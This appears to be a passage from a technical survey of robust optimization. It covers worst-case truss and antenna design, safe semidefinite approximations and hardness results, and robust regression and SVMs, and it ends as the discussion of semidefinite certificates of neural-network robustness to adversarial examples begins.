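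To write the problem as an SDP, let K be the stiffness matrix of the truss, which is a sum of one fixed matrix per bar, each multiplied by that bar's volume. Up to a constant factor, the compliance under a load p is p·K⁻¹p. For the loads p = Qu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, this equals u·(QᵀK⁻¹Q)u, and its maximum over the ball is the largest eigenvalue of QᵀK⁻¹Q. The maximum is at most τ exactly when τI − QᵀK⁻¹Q is positive semidefinite. By the Schur complement, this is the condition that

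[τI, Qᵀ; Q, K] is positive semidefinite.

The matrix is affine in τ and the bar volumes, so minimizing τ for a given total volume is an SDP.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's Proposition 3.1 extends this beyond trusses. For a single load p, the matrix in the design problem is [τ, pᵀ; p, K], and a change in p affects only its first row and column. Such a change has rank at most 2 and the form bdᵀ + dbᵀ, where d is a fixed vector and b depends on the data. Proposition 3.1 gives an exact SDP for any matrix constraint with changes of this form when b ranges over an ellipsoid. For a given vector z, the change adds 2(d·z)(b·z) to the quadratic form. This is linear in b, so its worst value has an explicit formula, and the S-lemma then handles every z with a single multiplier.

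### Linear programs and an antenna

In a truss, small errors in the load can be disastrous because the optimal design has no stiffness to spare in some directions. In linear programs, the trouble often comes from large terms that nearly cancel. For their NETLIB study, *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) had to guess which coefficients were uncertain. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) explains that they treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equality constraint or was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They treated a coefficient such as 8.598819 as uncertain because it probably came from a measurement.

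One of the problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a sum of terms to be at least 23.4, and errors of 0.01% can make the sum fall short by 450% of that amount. This can happen only if the absolute values of the terms add up to more than a million, which means that large terms nearly cancel. Robust solutions avoid such cancellations. Protecting the 13 fragile NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%, and interval and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets gave similar results.

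Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also applied the method to an antenna array. The task is a form of *beamforming*, in which engineers weight the signals of several antenna elements and combine them to make the array sensitive in some directions and insensitive in others. Their array has 40 concentric rings with radii from 0.1 to 4 wavelengths. Its response must lie between 0.9 and 1 for directions from 77 to 90 degrees above the plane of the rings. The goal is to minimize the *sidelobe level*, the largest response below 70 degrees. The problem is a linear program when the angles are restricted to a finite grid.

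The uncertainty comes from the hardware, which reproduces each weight only approximately. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed two robust designs for errors of up to 0.1% in each weight, one with an ellipsoid and one with separate intervals. They then tested all three designs with 100 sets of random errors at two error levels and obtained these sidelobe levels:

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
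|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, intervals | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Cancellation is again the cause. The response of a single ring never exceeds π, so errors of 0.1% can produce a sidelobe level of 536 only if the absolute values of the weights add up to at least 170,000. The ellipsoidal design adds a margin of Ωε√(Σxⱼ²Dⱼ²) to each constraint, where xⱼ is the weight of ring j, Dⱼ is its response in the given direction, ε is the error level and Ω is the radius of the ellipsoid. This margin grows with the weights, which keeps them from becoming huge in the solution.

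Robustness worsens the sidelobe level without errors from 0.018 to 0.065, but nobody could have built an array that achieved 0.018. The robust designs also held up in random trials with 2% errors, 20 times larger than those they were designed for, though the ellipsoidal design's response in the main beam then missed its limits by up to 0.009. No theorem covers errors of this size.

### The charge of over-conservatism

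A common objection to worst-case design is that the worst case rarely happens, so guarding against it wastes money or performance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski first reply that practical problems often have a nearly optimal solution that is also robust. The truss and NETLIB problems support this, but the antenna problem is an exception.

Their other reply is that the ellipsoid's smaller margin, which gives the antenna a lower sidelobe level than the intervals do, carries little risk if the errors really are random. For normally distributed data, the probability of a violation is at most e^(−Ω²/2). Raising Ω from 5.24 to 9.6 less than doubles the margin but lowers this bound from about one in a million to below 10⁻²⁰. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend this reasoning only if there are strong grounds to believe that the errors are random and that large errors are very rare.

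In the portfolio test by Bertsimas and colleagues, the exact probabilistic method lowered the probability of a loss by at most 2 to 3% compared with the ellipsoid. The exact method took 5.2 hours to solve eight instances, while solving 600 robust problems took less than ten minutes.

Robust counterparts can also be too cautious because they fix every decision in advance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2008), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, point out that a firm can often adjust later orders to the demand it has already seen. Other variables only help express the problem as a linear program and are not decisions. Suppose the data u lie in the unit disc and a bound t must be at least |u₁| + |u₂| for every u. The true worst case is √2, where both entries are 1/√2. The usual linear program adds variables y₁ and y₂ with −yᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ yᵢ and y₁ + y₂ ≤ t. If y₁ and y₂ may not depend on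 u, both must be at least 1, so t rises to 2. With n entries in a ball, t is too high by a factor of √n, the same as if the ball were replaced by its enclosing box.

One can avoid this by letting the variables depend on the data. Optimizing over all rules for doing so is usually intractable, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski restrict the rules to affine functions of the data. They report that this has greatly reduced conservatism in inventory problems. Affine rules do not help with the disc. Reversing the sign of u changes neither the disc nor the absolute values, so averaging an affine rule's values at u and −u gives a constant rule that works just as well.

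Another of their extensions, the *globalized* robust counterpart, covers data outside the uncertainty set. The constraint must hold throughout the set, and outside it the violation may be at most α times the distance to the set. The number α limits sensitivity much as a Lipschitz constant does.

### Where exactness ends

Computing the exact worst case of a sum of absolute values is NP-hard, even for a single ellipsoid. If the terms of the sum are the entries of Qu, with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, then the sum of their absolute values is the largest value of s·(Qu) over all vectors s with entries 1 and −1. For each s, the worst u gives ‖Qᵀs‖, so the squared worst case is the largest value of s·(QQᵀ)s over all such s. Maximizing this expression includes, as a special case, MAXCUT, the problem of splitting objects into two groups to separate as many linked pairs as possible. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that even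 approximating the robust optimum to within a factor close enough to 1 is NP-hard.

The same choice of signs makes convex quadratic constraints hard when the uncertainty set is an intersection of ellipsoids. Suppose the constraint is ‖Ax‖² ≤ 1, where A is a diagonal matrix with an uncertain diagonal a. For the design x = (1, …, 1), Ax = a, so the design is safe exactly when every possible a has length at most 1. Suppose also that the uncertainty set is a *parallelotope*, the image of a cube under a linear map M. This is an intersection of strips, which count as ellipsoids. The design is then safe exactly when the parallelotope lies inside the unit ball. The parallelotope's farthest point from the centre is a corner Ms, where s is again a vector of signs, and ‖Ms‖² = s·(MᵀM)s. Checking the design is trivial for a box with sides parallel to the axes, because all its corners are equally far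 from the centre, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that the check is NP-hard when the sides can tilt freely.

For SDPs with uncertain data, a single ellipsoid is enough to cause intractability. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider the question of whether I − (u₁A₁ + … + uₖAₖ) is positive semidefinite for every u in the unit ball, where the Aᵢ are given symmetric matrices. For a unit vector z, the worst u makes z·(u₁A₁ + … + uₖAₖ)z equal to the square root of

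(z·A₁z)² + … + (z·Aₖz)².

The question is whether this sum ever exceeds 1. The sum is a polynomial of degree four in z, but the S-lemma applies only to quadratic functions.

They show that answering it would also solve the *partition problem*, which asks whether one can split a list of integers a₁, …, aₗ into two groups with equal totals. It is convenient to rescale z to have squared length l. For each pair p < q, choose a matrix whose quadratic form is √2 zₚz_q. The squares of these forms add up to

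l² − (z₁⁴ + … + zₗ⁴).

This reaches its maximum, l² − l, exactly when every entry of z is 1 or −1. The construction then adds the matrix I − aaᵀ/(1 + ‖a‖²). The square of this matrix's quadratic form is at most l², and on the sphere it equals l² exactly when a·z = 0. The total can therefore reach 2l² − l only if some vector of signs has a·z = 0, which means that the integers with a plus sign have the same sum as those with a minus sign. For the list 1, 2, 3, the signs (1, 1, −1) give 15. If a list cannot be split evenly, the maximum is detectably lower, because the aᵢ are integers.

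Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's hardness results apply to families of problems whose individual members can still be easy. The robust truss problem is a semidefinite program (SDP) whose data vary over an ellipsoid, but its rank-2 structure excludes the matrices needed to encode the partition problem.

### Safe approximations

When no tractable exact reformulation is available, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski replace the robust counterpart with a tractable problem that accepts only safe designs but may reject some safe ones. They measure the conservatism of this approximation by enlarging the uncertainty set around the nominal data. The conservatism is at most α if every rejected design would be unsafe for a set enlarged by any factor greater than α, and an exact method has α = 1.

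Theorem 3.4 in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski gives such an approximation for any uncertain SDP. In the simplest case, the matrix I + u₁A₁ + … + uₖAₖ must be positive semidefinite for all u in the unit ball. The approximation instead requires that

I − (A₁² + … + Aₖ²) is positive semidefinite.

This is safe. For any unit vector z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the absolute value of z·(u₁A₁ + … + uₖAₖ)z by √((z·A₁z)² + … + (z·Aₖz)²). Since |z·Aⱼz| ≤ ‖Aⱼz‖, this bound is at most √(z·(A₁² + … + Aₖ²)z), which the requirement limits to 1. When the nominal matrix also depends on the design, the Schur complement turns the requirement into one large matrix inequality.

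For l-by-l matrices and k uncertain parameters, the conservatism is at most γ·min(√k, √l), where γ = 1 if the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid. Otherwise, γ measures how closely an ellipsoid approximates the set. For an intersection of m ellipsoids centred at the nominal data, the bound holds with γ = √m.

For the truss's load ellipsoid, the approximation requires the sum of all 20 eigenvalues of QᵀK⁻¹Q to be at most τ, whereas the exact condition requires only the largest to be at most τ. The approximation can therefore overstate the worst compliance by a factor of up to 20. Since compliance grows with the square of the load, this corresponds to a factor of √20, or about 4.5, in the size of the ellipsoid, consistent with the theorem.

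Later results removed the dependence on problem size in some cases. The *matrix cube theorem* concerns matrices A₀ + u₁A₁ + … + u_L A_L, where each uⱼ varies independently between −ρ and ρ. Checking directly that all these matrices are positive semidefinite would involve the 2^L corners of the cube of parameter values. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2004) gave a sufficient condition that avoids this check in *On Approximate Robust Counterparts of Uncertain Semidefinite and Conic Quadratic Programs*. They look for matrices Xⱼ such that Xⱼ − Aⱼ, Xⱼ + Aⱼ and A₀ − ρ(X₁ + … + X_L) are all positive semidefinite. Each Xⱼ bounds the effect of one parameter in both directions, so the sum bounds their joint effect.

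This is somewhat conservative, because the worst directions for different parameters need not coincide. For example, let A₀ = I, A₁ = [1, 0; 0, −1] and A₂ = [0, 1; 1, 0]. The eigenvalues of u₁A₁ + u₂A₂ are ±√(u₁² + u₂²), so the true limit is ρ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The approximation requires matrices X₁ and X₂ that each have trace at least 2, which limits ρ to 0.5. It therefore underestimates the true limit by a factor of √2.

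The matrix cube theorem bounds the conservatism by a factor that depends only on the largest rank among A₁, …, A_L, not on the number of parameters or the size of the matrices. The factor is 1 for rank 1, π/2 for rank 2 and 2 for rank 4. The proof assumes that no suitable Xⱼ exist and uses the dual SDP to construct a random vector ξ. On average over ξ, the most that parameters in a box enlarged by this factor can subtract from ξᵀA₀ξ is greater than ξᵀA₀ξ itself, so the matrix inequality must fail for some ξ and some parameters in that box. The factor for rank k comes from comparing the average of |λ₁g₁² + … + λₖgₖ²|, where the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, with |λ₁| + … + |λₖ|. The two are equal when there is one term. Two terms of opposite sign partly cancel, and the average can fall to 2/π of |λ₁| + |λ₂|.

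Low ranks are common in control theory. Suppose a system's state z changes at the rate Az, and each entry of A varies over time within a known interval. As with the motor, a single quadratic function of the state that decreases for every possible A proves stability. If all entries of a 5-by-5 matrix are uncertain, the requirement has 2²⁵ corners, or about 34 million. Each entry contributes a matrix of rank at most 2. The approximation therefore certifies error levels up to at least 2/π, or 64%, of the highest level for which such a quadratic function exists. (The system may be stable beyond that level, since the lack of a common quadratic function does not imply instability.)

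The factor π/2 also applies to the sign problems behind the hardness results. If M is positive definite, the standard SDP relaxation overstates the maximum of s·Ms over sign vectors s by a factor of at most π/2, which Nesterov first proved by another method. In the example of dividing three objects into two groups, the relaxation gives a bound of 2.25 on the number of separated pairs, while the true maximum is 2. The worst case of a sum of absolute values over an ellipsoid is the square root of such a maximum, so the relaxation overstates it by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. The linear program with fixed variables yᵢ can overstate it by a factor of √n.

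When a convex quadratic constraint has data in an intersection of ellipsoids with a common centre, the S-procedure gives a safe SDP with one multiplier per ellipsoid. The *approximate S-lemma* of Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos limits its conservatism to

√(3.6 + 2 ln R),

where R is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that define the ellipsoids. For 100 ellipsoids in 100 dimensions, each bounded in every direction, R is 10,000 and the factor is about 4.7. It stays below 6 until R exceeds ten million. For a box the factor is at most π/2, and for a single ellipsoid it is 1, which is the exact result from the S-lemma.

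Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used this approximation for a second version of the antenna problem, in which the goal is to minimize the root-mean-square distance between the antenna's response and an ideal one. The ordinary least-squares design has a distance of 0.014 without errors, but 2.9 to 19.6 with random errors of 2%. The robust design, computed for a box of errors of that size, has a distance of about 0.025 with or without the errors.

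They argue that a moderate factor matters little because engineers rarely know the size of the errors that precisely. This is more convincing for π/2 than for √20. The factor also applies to the size of the uncertainty set, not to the cost of the design. The approximate optimum costs no more than the exact robust optimum for a set α times as large, but if no design can withstand that larger set, this gives no bound on the cost.

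### Designs that are nonlinear in the uncertain data

So far the data have entered the constraints linearly or quadratically. For a chemical reactor or a moving robot, a simulation computes the outcome, which can depend on the data in a more complicated way. Diehl, in *Robust Optimization*, lists the cases that still have an exact finite formulation. In these cases, either the data take finitely many values, or the constraint function is convex in the data on a polytope (where the worst case is at a corner), affine on a norm-bounded set, concave on a convex set, or quadratic on a ball.

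For other functions, engineers often linearize. Let F(x, w) be the constraint function for design x and data w in the unit ball, and let ∇F be its gradient with respect to w. The linearized worst case is

F(x, 0) + ‖∇F(x, 0)‖.

Diehl, Bock and Kostina applied this approach in 2006 to systems that evolve over time. They calculated the gradient with adjoint methods, which run a simulation backwards and remain efficient with many uncertain parameters.

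The linearized value can be above or below the true worst case. If F is concave in w, its graph lies below its tangent plane, so the linearized value is a safe bound. But for F = ζ², where ζ ranges from −ρ to ρ, the slope at zero is zero, so the linearized value is zero while the true worst case is ρ². The error shrinks quickly as the uncertainty set gets smaller, which is why the approach often works in practice, but a design that satisfies the linearized constraint may still be unsafe.

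Diehl (2015) describes how to repair this with Taylor's theorem when a bound on the curvature is available. If w·(∇²F)w ≤ L for every w in the ball, with the second derivatives evaluated at every point of the ball, then adding L/2 to the linearized value gives a true upper bound. For ζ² the correction is ρ² and the bound is exact. The second derivatives at the nominal data are not enough to establish L, and finding a valid L for a simulation can be the hardest part of the task.

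A less conservative method uses a nonnegative multiplier λ. Since 1 − ‖w‖² is nonnegative in the ball, F(x, w) + λ(1 − ‖w‖²) is never smaller than F(x, w) there. If λ is large enough, the sum is concave in w, and a computer can find its global maximum, which is an upper bound on the worst case. Diehl notes that this Lagrangian relaxation is exact for concave and quadratic functions. For the damage δ₁² + δ₂ on the unit disc, linearization at the centre gives 1, which is too low. The curvature correction gives 2, and the multiplier λ = 1 gives the true value of 1.25. *Nonlinear robust optimization via sequential convex bilevel programming* also starts from a curvature bound and replaces the search for the worst data with a concave maximization, which gives a provably less conservative bound than existing ones based on linearization.

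*Tractable approximation of hard uncertain optimization problems* (2018) gives another method for functions that are convex in the data. It moves the nonlinearity into a new uncertainty set. If the original set is a polytope, the resulting adjustable problem is linear in both the variables and the data. Restricting the adjustable variables to affine rules then gives a safe approximation. The method covers norms, sums of maxima and convex quadratic functions, among others.

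Linearization remains common in structural design, even in work that treats other parts of the problem exactly. Kanno (2021), in *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments*, limits the probability of structural failure when engineers know the mean and covariance of the errors only roughly. He first linearizes the structure's performance in the errors and then converts the requirement exactly into matrix inequalities, so the guarantee holds for the linearized structure.

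Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo took a different approach in work published in 2010, which needs neither a formula for F nor a curvature bound. At a given design x, they run gradient searches from several starting points to find the most harmful errors of length at most Γ. They then move the design in a direction d that has a negative dot product with every harmful error Δ found so far. After a move by d, the harmful point x + Δ lies at a squared distance of

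‖Δ − d‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2d·Δ + ‖d‖²

from the new design. If Δ has length Γ, this is more than Γ², so the harmful point is now out of reach. Finding a good direction is an SOCP. The process stops when no direction leads away from all the harmful errors.

Unlike linearization, this method evaluates the real function at real data points, so every harmful error it finds is genuine. But the largest damage it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, so the search, like an attack on a classifier, cannot prove a design safe. A design that is only locally optimal performs worse than the best one, but it is still safe if its worst-case bound is valid. Stopping at a local optimum in the data is more serious, because the search can miss the worst error and an unsafe design may be accepted.

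## Learned models whose worst-case sensitivity can be computed exactly, 1997–2010

Training a model is an optimization problem in which the training examples are the data and the model's weights are the design. El Ghaoui and Lebret's robust least squares was therefore already a robust learning method in 1997. Over the next decade, researchers treated other simple models the same way and found that protecting against errors in the training data is often equivalent to penalizing large weights. Statisticians had long used such penalties, known as *regularization*, to stop models from fitting noise.

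### Linear predictors

From here on, x is an input and w is the vector of learned weights. A linear predictor outputs w·x + b, so the largest change in its output over an ellipsoid of input changes Pu is ‖Pᵀw‖.

The condition ‖Pᵀw‖ ≤ s limits the model's sensitivity and is a second-order cone constraint on w, so training under it remains a convex problem if the loss is convex. One can also add a multiple of ‖Pᵀw‖ to the loss. For a convex loss, the two approaches give the same models, because any solution under a positive limit s also minimizes the penalized loss for some penalty weight. If each input entry varies separately by up to ε, the largest output change is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the matching penalty is the sum of absolute weights.

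The formula also gives an exact check of a trained classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, apply it to an input known only to lie in an ellipsoid with centre c. Every point of the ellipsoid gets the same label if |w·c + b| exceeds ‖Pᵀw‖. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and P = diag(1, 0.5), the score can change by at most about 3.61. The label therefore cannot change if the score at the centre is 4, but it can if the score is 3. With a score of 3, about 4% of the ellipse lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Shivaswamy and colleagues count such an input as a full error in their worst-case measure and as 4% of an error in a milder one.

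### Robust regression

Let the rows of A be the training inputs and y the target values. When only A has errors, robust least squares minimizes ‖Aw − y‖ + ρ‖w‖. This resembles ridge regression, which minimizes ‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖².

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, instead set a separate limit on the errors in each column of A, which holds all the measurements of one feature. If column j can change by any vector of length up to cⱼ, the worst residual is exactly

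‖Aw − y‖ + c₁|w₁| + … + cₘ|wₘ|.

As in robust least squares, the worst errors all point along the residual, with signs that make their contributions add up. When the limits are equal, this is a form of the *lasso*, a regression method known for setting many weights to exactly zero.

Robustness gives a reason for these zeros. With a single feature a, a weight of zero is optimal exactly when |a·y| ≤ c‖y‖, which is also when an error of length at most c can make the feature perpendicular to y. The lasso therefore drops the feature if an allowed error could account for its whole relationship with the target. With several features, the same test applies to each one, with the residual at the optimum in place of y.

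The usual lasso squares the residual. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes a theorem that the squared and unsquared versions have the same minimizers once one retunes the penalty weight. If the squared version uses half the squared residual, its weight is the unsquared version's weight, c, times the length of the residual at the solution. The squared version's weight is therefore not itself an error size, and the conversion fails when the residual is zero.

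Other uncertainty sets give other penalties. Xu and colleagues show that jointly limiting the lengths of the column errors, measured in some norm, produces a penalty in the dual norm. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression* (2014) interprets the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, as protection against a sum of two errors, one limited separately for each feature and the other limited in total size.

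### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier for two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Training a linear SVM minimizes the sum of the *hinge losses* max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) over the training examples, plus a penalty on ‖w‖. An example has zero loss only if its score w·x + b has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let the training inputs move by δ₁, …, δₘ, with ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c. If no hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data, the worst total hinge loss is exactly the total on the unmoved inputs plus c‖w‖.

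The condition guarantees that at least one training example is on the wrong side of the boundary. That example's loss is already positive, so moving it by c in the worst direction adds the full c‖w‖. No other way of dividing c among the inputs raises the total loss more, because moving an input by some distance raises its loss by at most that distance times ‖w‖.

For separable data, the penalized loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss but can exceed it. For example, with one input at 2 labeled 1, another at −2 labeled −1, w = 1 and b = 0, both scores have size 2. Moving the inputs by a total of 1 therefore leaves the loss at zero, although the penalty c‖w‖ is 1.

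The equivalence also depends on the inputs sharing one budget. If each of the m inputs can move by c, the total movement can reach mc and the penalty can reach mc‖w‖. Xu and colleagues argue that this explains why, when the errors are random noise, ordinary regularized SVMs often outperform classifiers built to withstand separate errors.

If the errors lie in an ellipsoid, the penalty becomes ‖Pᵀw‖. Xu and colleagues use this to interpret the common practice of rescaling features to similar variances before training. A ball of errors in the rescaled features is an ellipsoid in the original ones, which allows larger errors in the features that vary more.

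Sometimes the uncertainty differs from one training example to another, for instance when some have missing measurements. Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004), in *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, treated each example as a normal distribution. Their 2006 paper covers any distribution with a given mean x̄ᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. The constraint for example i is

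yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γᵢ‖Σᵢ^(1/2)w‖,

where ξᵢ ≥ 0 is a violation that the objective penalizes. This is the robust linear constraint for an ellipsoid of radius γᵢ, so training is an SOCP. Each example has its own ellipsoid, so in general no single penalty on w can replace these terms.

The probability κ with which the constraint must hold determines the radius γ. Without further assumptions about the distribution, γ = √(κ/(1 − κ)), which is 3 for κ = 0.9. For a normal distribution, the same κ gives a γ of only 1.28. If κ is below one half, the normal formula gives a negative γ and the problem is no longer convex. Both papers report better results with this approach than with filling in the missing values and then training as usual.

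### Robust training and changed inputs

Robustness to errors in the training data differs from insensitivity to changes in a new input, although the same norm of the weight vector w appears in both. A robust training method minimizes the worst-case loss over possible errors in the training set. A sensitivity bound applies to a trained model regardless of how its weights were chosen.

The earlier equation 0.1w = 1 illustrates the difference. For errors of up to 0.05, robust least squares keeps w = 10 because that weight minimizes the worst-case residual. The weight is still large enough that a change of 0.05 in a new input moves the prediction by 0.5.

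The budgets also differ. In an SVM trained with c = 1 on 1,000 examples, the errors average at most 0.001 per example. A new input x keeps its label under any change shorter than its distance to the decision boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Whatever the value of c, this distance can be large for one input and almost zero for another.

Xu and colleagues connect robust training to performance on new data by treating test examples as perturbed copies of training examples. They pair each test example with a training example of the same label at most c away. The expected error rate is then at most the average training hinge loss plus c‖w‖ plus a term for unpaired examples. That term tends to zero as the sample grows, because the training and test samples eventually fill the same small cells of the input space in nearly equal numbers. Xu and colleagues use this bound to prove that certain SVMs approach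 the lowest possible error rate. But for ten features in a unit cube and c = 0.1, the proof needs about 10¹⁵ cells for each label, and the bound is uninformative until the examples outnumber the cells. The bound also covers only the average error on unperturbed test data and gives no guarantee for an attacked input.

*Adversarial training* is closer to the second problem. It minimizes the training loss when each input can move to the worst point of its own ball of radius δ. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place this method and the lasso in one family. Let rᵢ be the residual of example i, and let example i move by tᵢ. The worst mean squared residual is the largest value of the mean of

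(|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖)²,

where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the movement, and the mean of tᵢᵖ is at most δᵖ for some p ≥ 2.

For p = 2 the examples share a budget, and the largest value is (R + δ‖w‖)², where R is the root-mean-square residual. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing R + δ‖w‖, so the equivalence with regularization is exact. If δ limits the change in each input entry, this is the un-squared lasso. As p tends to infinity, every tᵢ has the limit δ, which gives adversarial training. Expanding the square then gives

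mean of rᵢ² + 2δ‖w‖ × (mean of |rᵢ|) + δ²‖w‖².

The middle term depends on how well the model fits, so this is not the squared loss plus a fixed penalty. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent as ridge regression with a learning rate and penalty that change as it proceeds. The final weights can match those of ordinary ridge regression, but only under assumptions about the data and the radius.

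Stefansson and colleagues also show that a larger radius does not always make the model less sensitive. With more features than examples and linearly independent training inputs, every radius below a threshold gives the same weights, which are the smallest that fit the training data exactly, including its noise. Above another threshold, the optimal weights are all zero. For 0.1w = 1, where the input 0.1 is uncertain, the solution is w = 10 for every radius below 0.1 and w = 0 for every radius above it.

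Models that perform well on ordinary test data can also be less robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes results by Javanmard, Hassani and colleagues on adversarially trained linear models and two-layer networks. Models with more parameters than training examples had the lowest ordinary error, but not the lowest error under stronger attacks on future inputs.

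### Quadratic models

The exact class extends beyond linear predictors. Suppose the output is x·Qx + q·x + r, where the symmetric matrix Q can have eigenvalues of both signs, so that the model is neither convex nor concave. For inputs c + Pu, the output changes by u·Mu + g·u, with M = PᵀQP and g = Pᵀ(2Qc + q). By the S-lemma, the largest increase over the ellipsoid is the smallest t for which some λ ≥ 0 makes

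[λI − M, −g/2; −gᵀ/2, t − λ] positive semidefinite.

Reversing the signs of M and g gives the largest decrease.

Consider the model x₁x₂, which represents an interaction between two features, at the input (1, 0). If the input can move anywhere within distance 1, the output rises by u₂ + u₁u₂. The gradient at (1, 0) has length 1, so a linear estimate of the largest rise is 1. The SDP gives 3√3/4, or about 1.30, with λ = √3/2, and the change (1/2, √3/2) attains it. The proof that nothing exceeds this value is the identity

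3√3/4 − u₂ − u₁u₂ = (√3/2)(1 − ‖u‖²) + (√3/2)(u₁ − u₂/√3)² + (1/√3)(u₂ − √3/2)².

No term on the right is negative when ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

A classifier with a quadratic score for each class is just as easy to verify, because the difference between two quadratic scores is also quadratic. Solving one SDP per competing class shows whether any input in the ellipsoid changes the predicted class.

Adding limits on individual input entries, such as the permitted range of each pixel, removes this exactness. Jeyakumar and Li note that maximizing a quadratic function over the intersection of a ball and a box is NP-hard. If the ball and box have the same centre, the SDP relaxation overstates the largest increase by a factor of at most 2 ln(6n + 6), which is about 17 for an image with 784 pixels. But a black pixel can only become brighter, so its range of changes is not centred at zero. Jeyakumar and Li give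 a one-variable example with a true maximum of 0 and a bound of 1, which shows that no such factor holds for one-sided limits in general.

Their condition for exactness under extra linear constraints does not hold in this case. It requires the largest eigenvalue of M to occur more times than there are independent constraints, and a box in n dimensions already has n. Even one extra constraint, such as a limit on total brightness, requires a repeated largest eigenvalue, which is unlikely in a matrix fitted to noisy data.

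### Gaussian kernels and hidden layers

A kernel method maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, called the *feature space*, and uses a linear predictor there. It needs only the dot products Φ(x)·Φ(x′), which a kernel function k(x, x′) computes. With the kernel (1 + x·x′)², the output is a quadratic function of x, so the S-lemma applies. With the Gaussian kernel e^(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), the output is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs and can have many separate peaks and valleys.

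Xu and colleagues extend their SVM equivalence to errors in the feature space. The Gaussian kernel makes training data separable, however, so the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst training loss. For a changed input, the Gaussian kernel gives

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ = √(2 − 2e^(−‖δ‖²/(2σ²))).

Multiplying this by the length of the weight vector in the feature space gives a valid bound on the output change. The bound is generally loose, because most points near Φ(x) do not correspond to any input. For a single bump of height 1 and width σ = 1, with x at its peak, the bound for input changes of length up to 1 is about 0.89, but the output falls by at most 0.39 and cannot rise. An appendix to the SVM paper claims that the corresponding bound on the largest output is exact for kernels of this type, but this example contradicts that claim.

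If the kernel is not smooth, robustness in the feature space may give no protection. Xu and colleagues consider a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. Any two different inputs are √2 apart in feature space, however similar they are. The classifier gives the same label to every input outside the training set, and its test error stays as high as 50% for any penalty weight.

Hidden layers can also make the worst case hard to compute. If a network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, the output is quadratic and the exact SDP still works. A single ReLU neuron is also easy to handle. Because max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, the neuron's largest output over an ellipsoid with centre c is max(0, w·c + b + ‖Pᵀw‖). But two ReLUs can represent an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). One hidden layer can therefore compute any sum of absolute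 values of linear functions, and maximizing such a sum is NP-hard even over a single ellipsoid.

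## The first semidefinite certificates for neural networks, 2018–2020

By 2018, researchers had repeatedly proposed defences against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, and others had broken them with stronger attacks. Exact methods could take hours for a single input, even on networks with a few hundred hidden neurons, so networks with hidden layers needed bounds that were safe, even if not exact. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried to end the cycle of defences and attacks with bounds that hold against every attack within a given uncertainty set.

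Their first certificate applies to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose each pixel can change by up to ε. The score of a wrong class relative to the correct one can then rise by at most ε times the largest sum of its absolute slopes with respect to the pixels, taken over the box of allowed inputs. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so they let each neuron's slope take any value between 0 and 1 and maximized over all combinations. This quadratic problem resembles MAXCUT, and they relaxed it to a semidefinite program (SDP) in the same way, by replacing signs with vectors. The SDP depends only on the weights, so they had to solve it just once per pair of classes. But the resulting bound on the slopes is the same for every image, and it allows combinations of neuron slopes that may not occur near any of them. The bound was too loose to be useful on most networks that they had not trained to keep it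 small.

### A ReLU as three constraints

Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, published a relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. It describes the neurons themselves instead of their slopes. The relation z = max(0, x) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

The equation requires z to be either 0 or x, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. The limits lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ on an input entry can also be written as the quadratic constraint (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.

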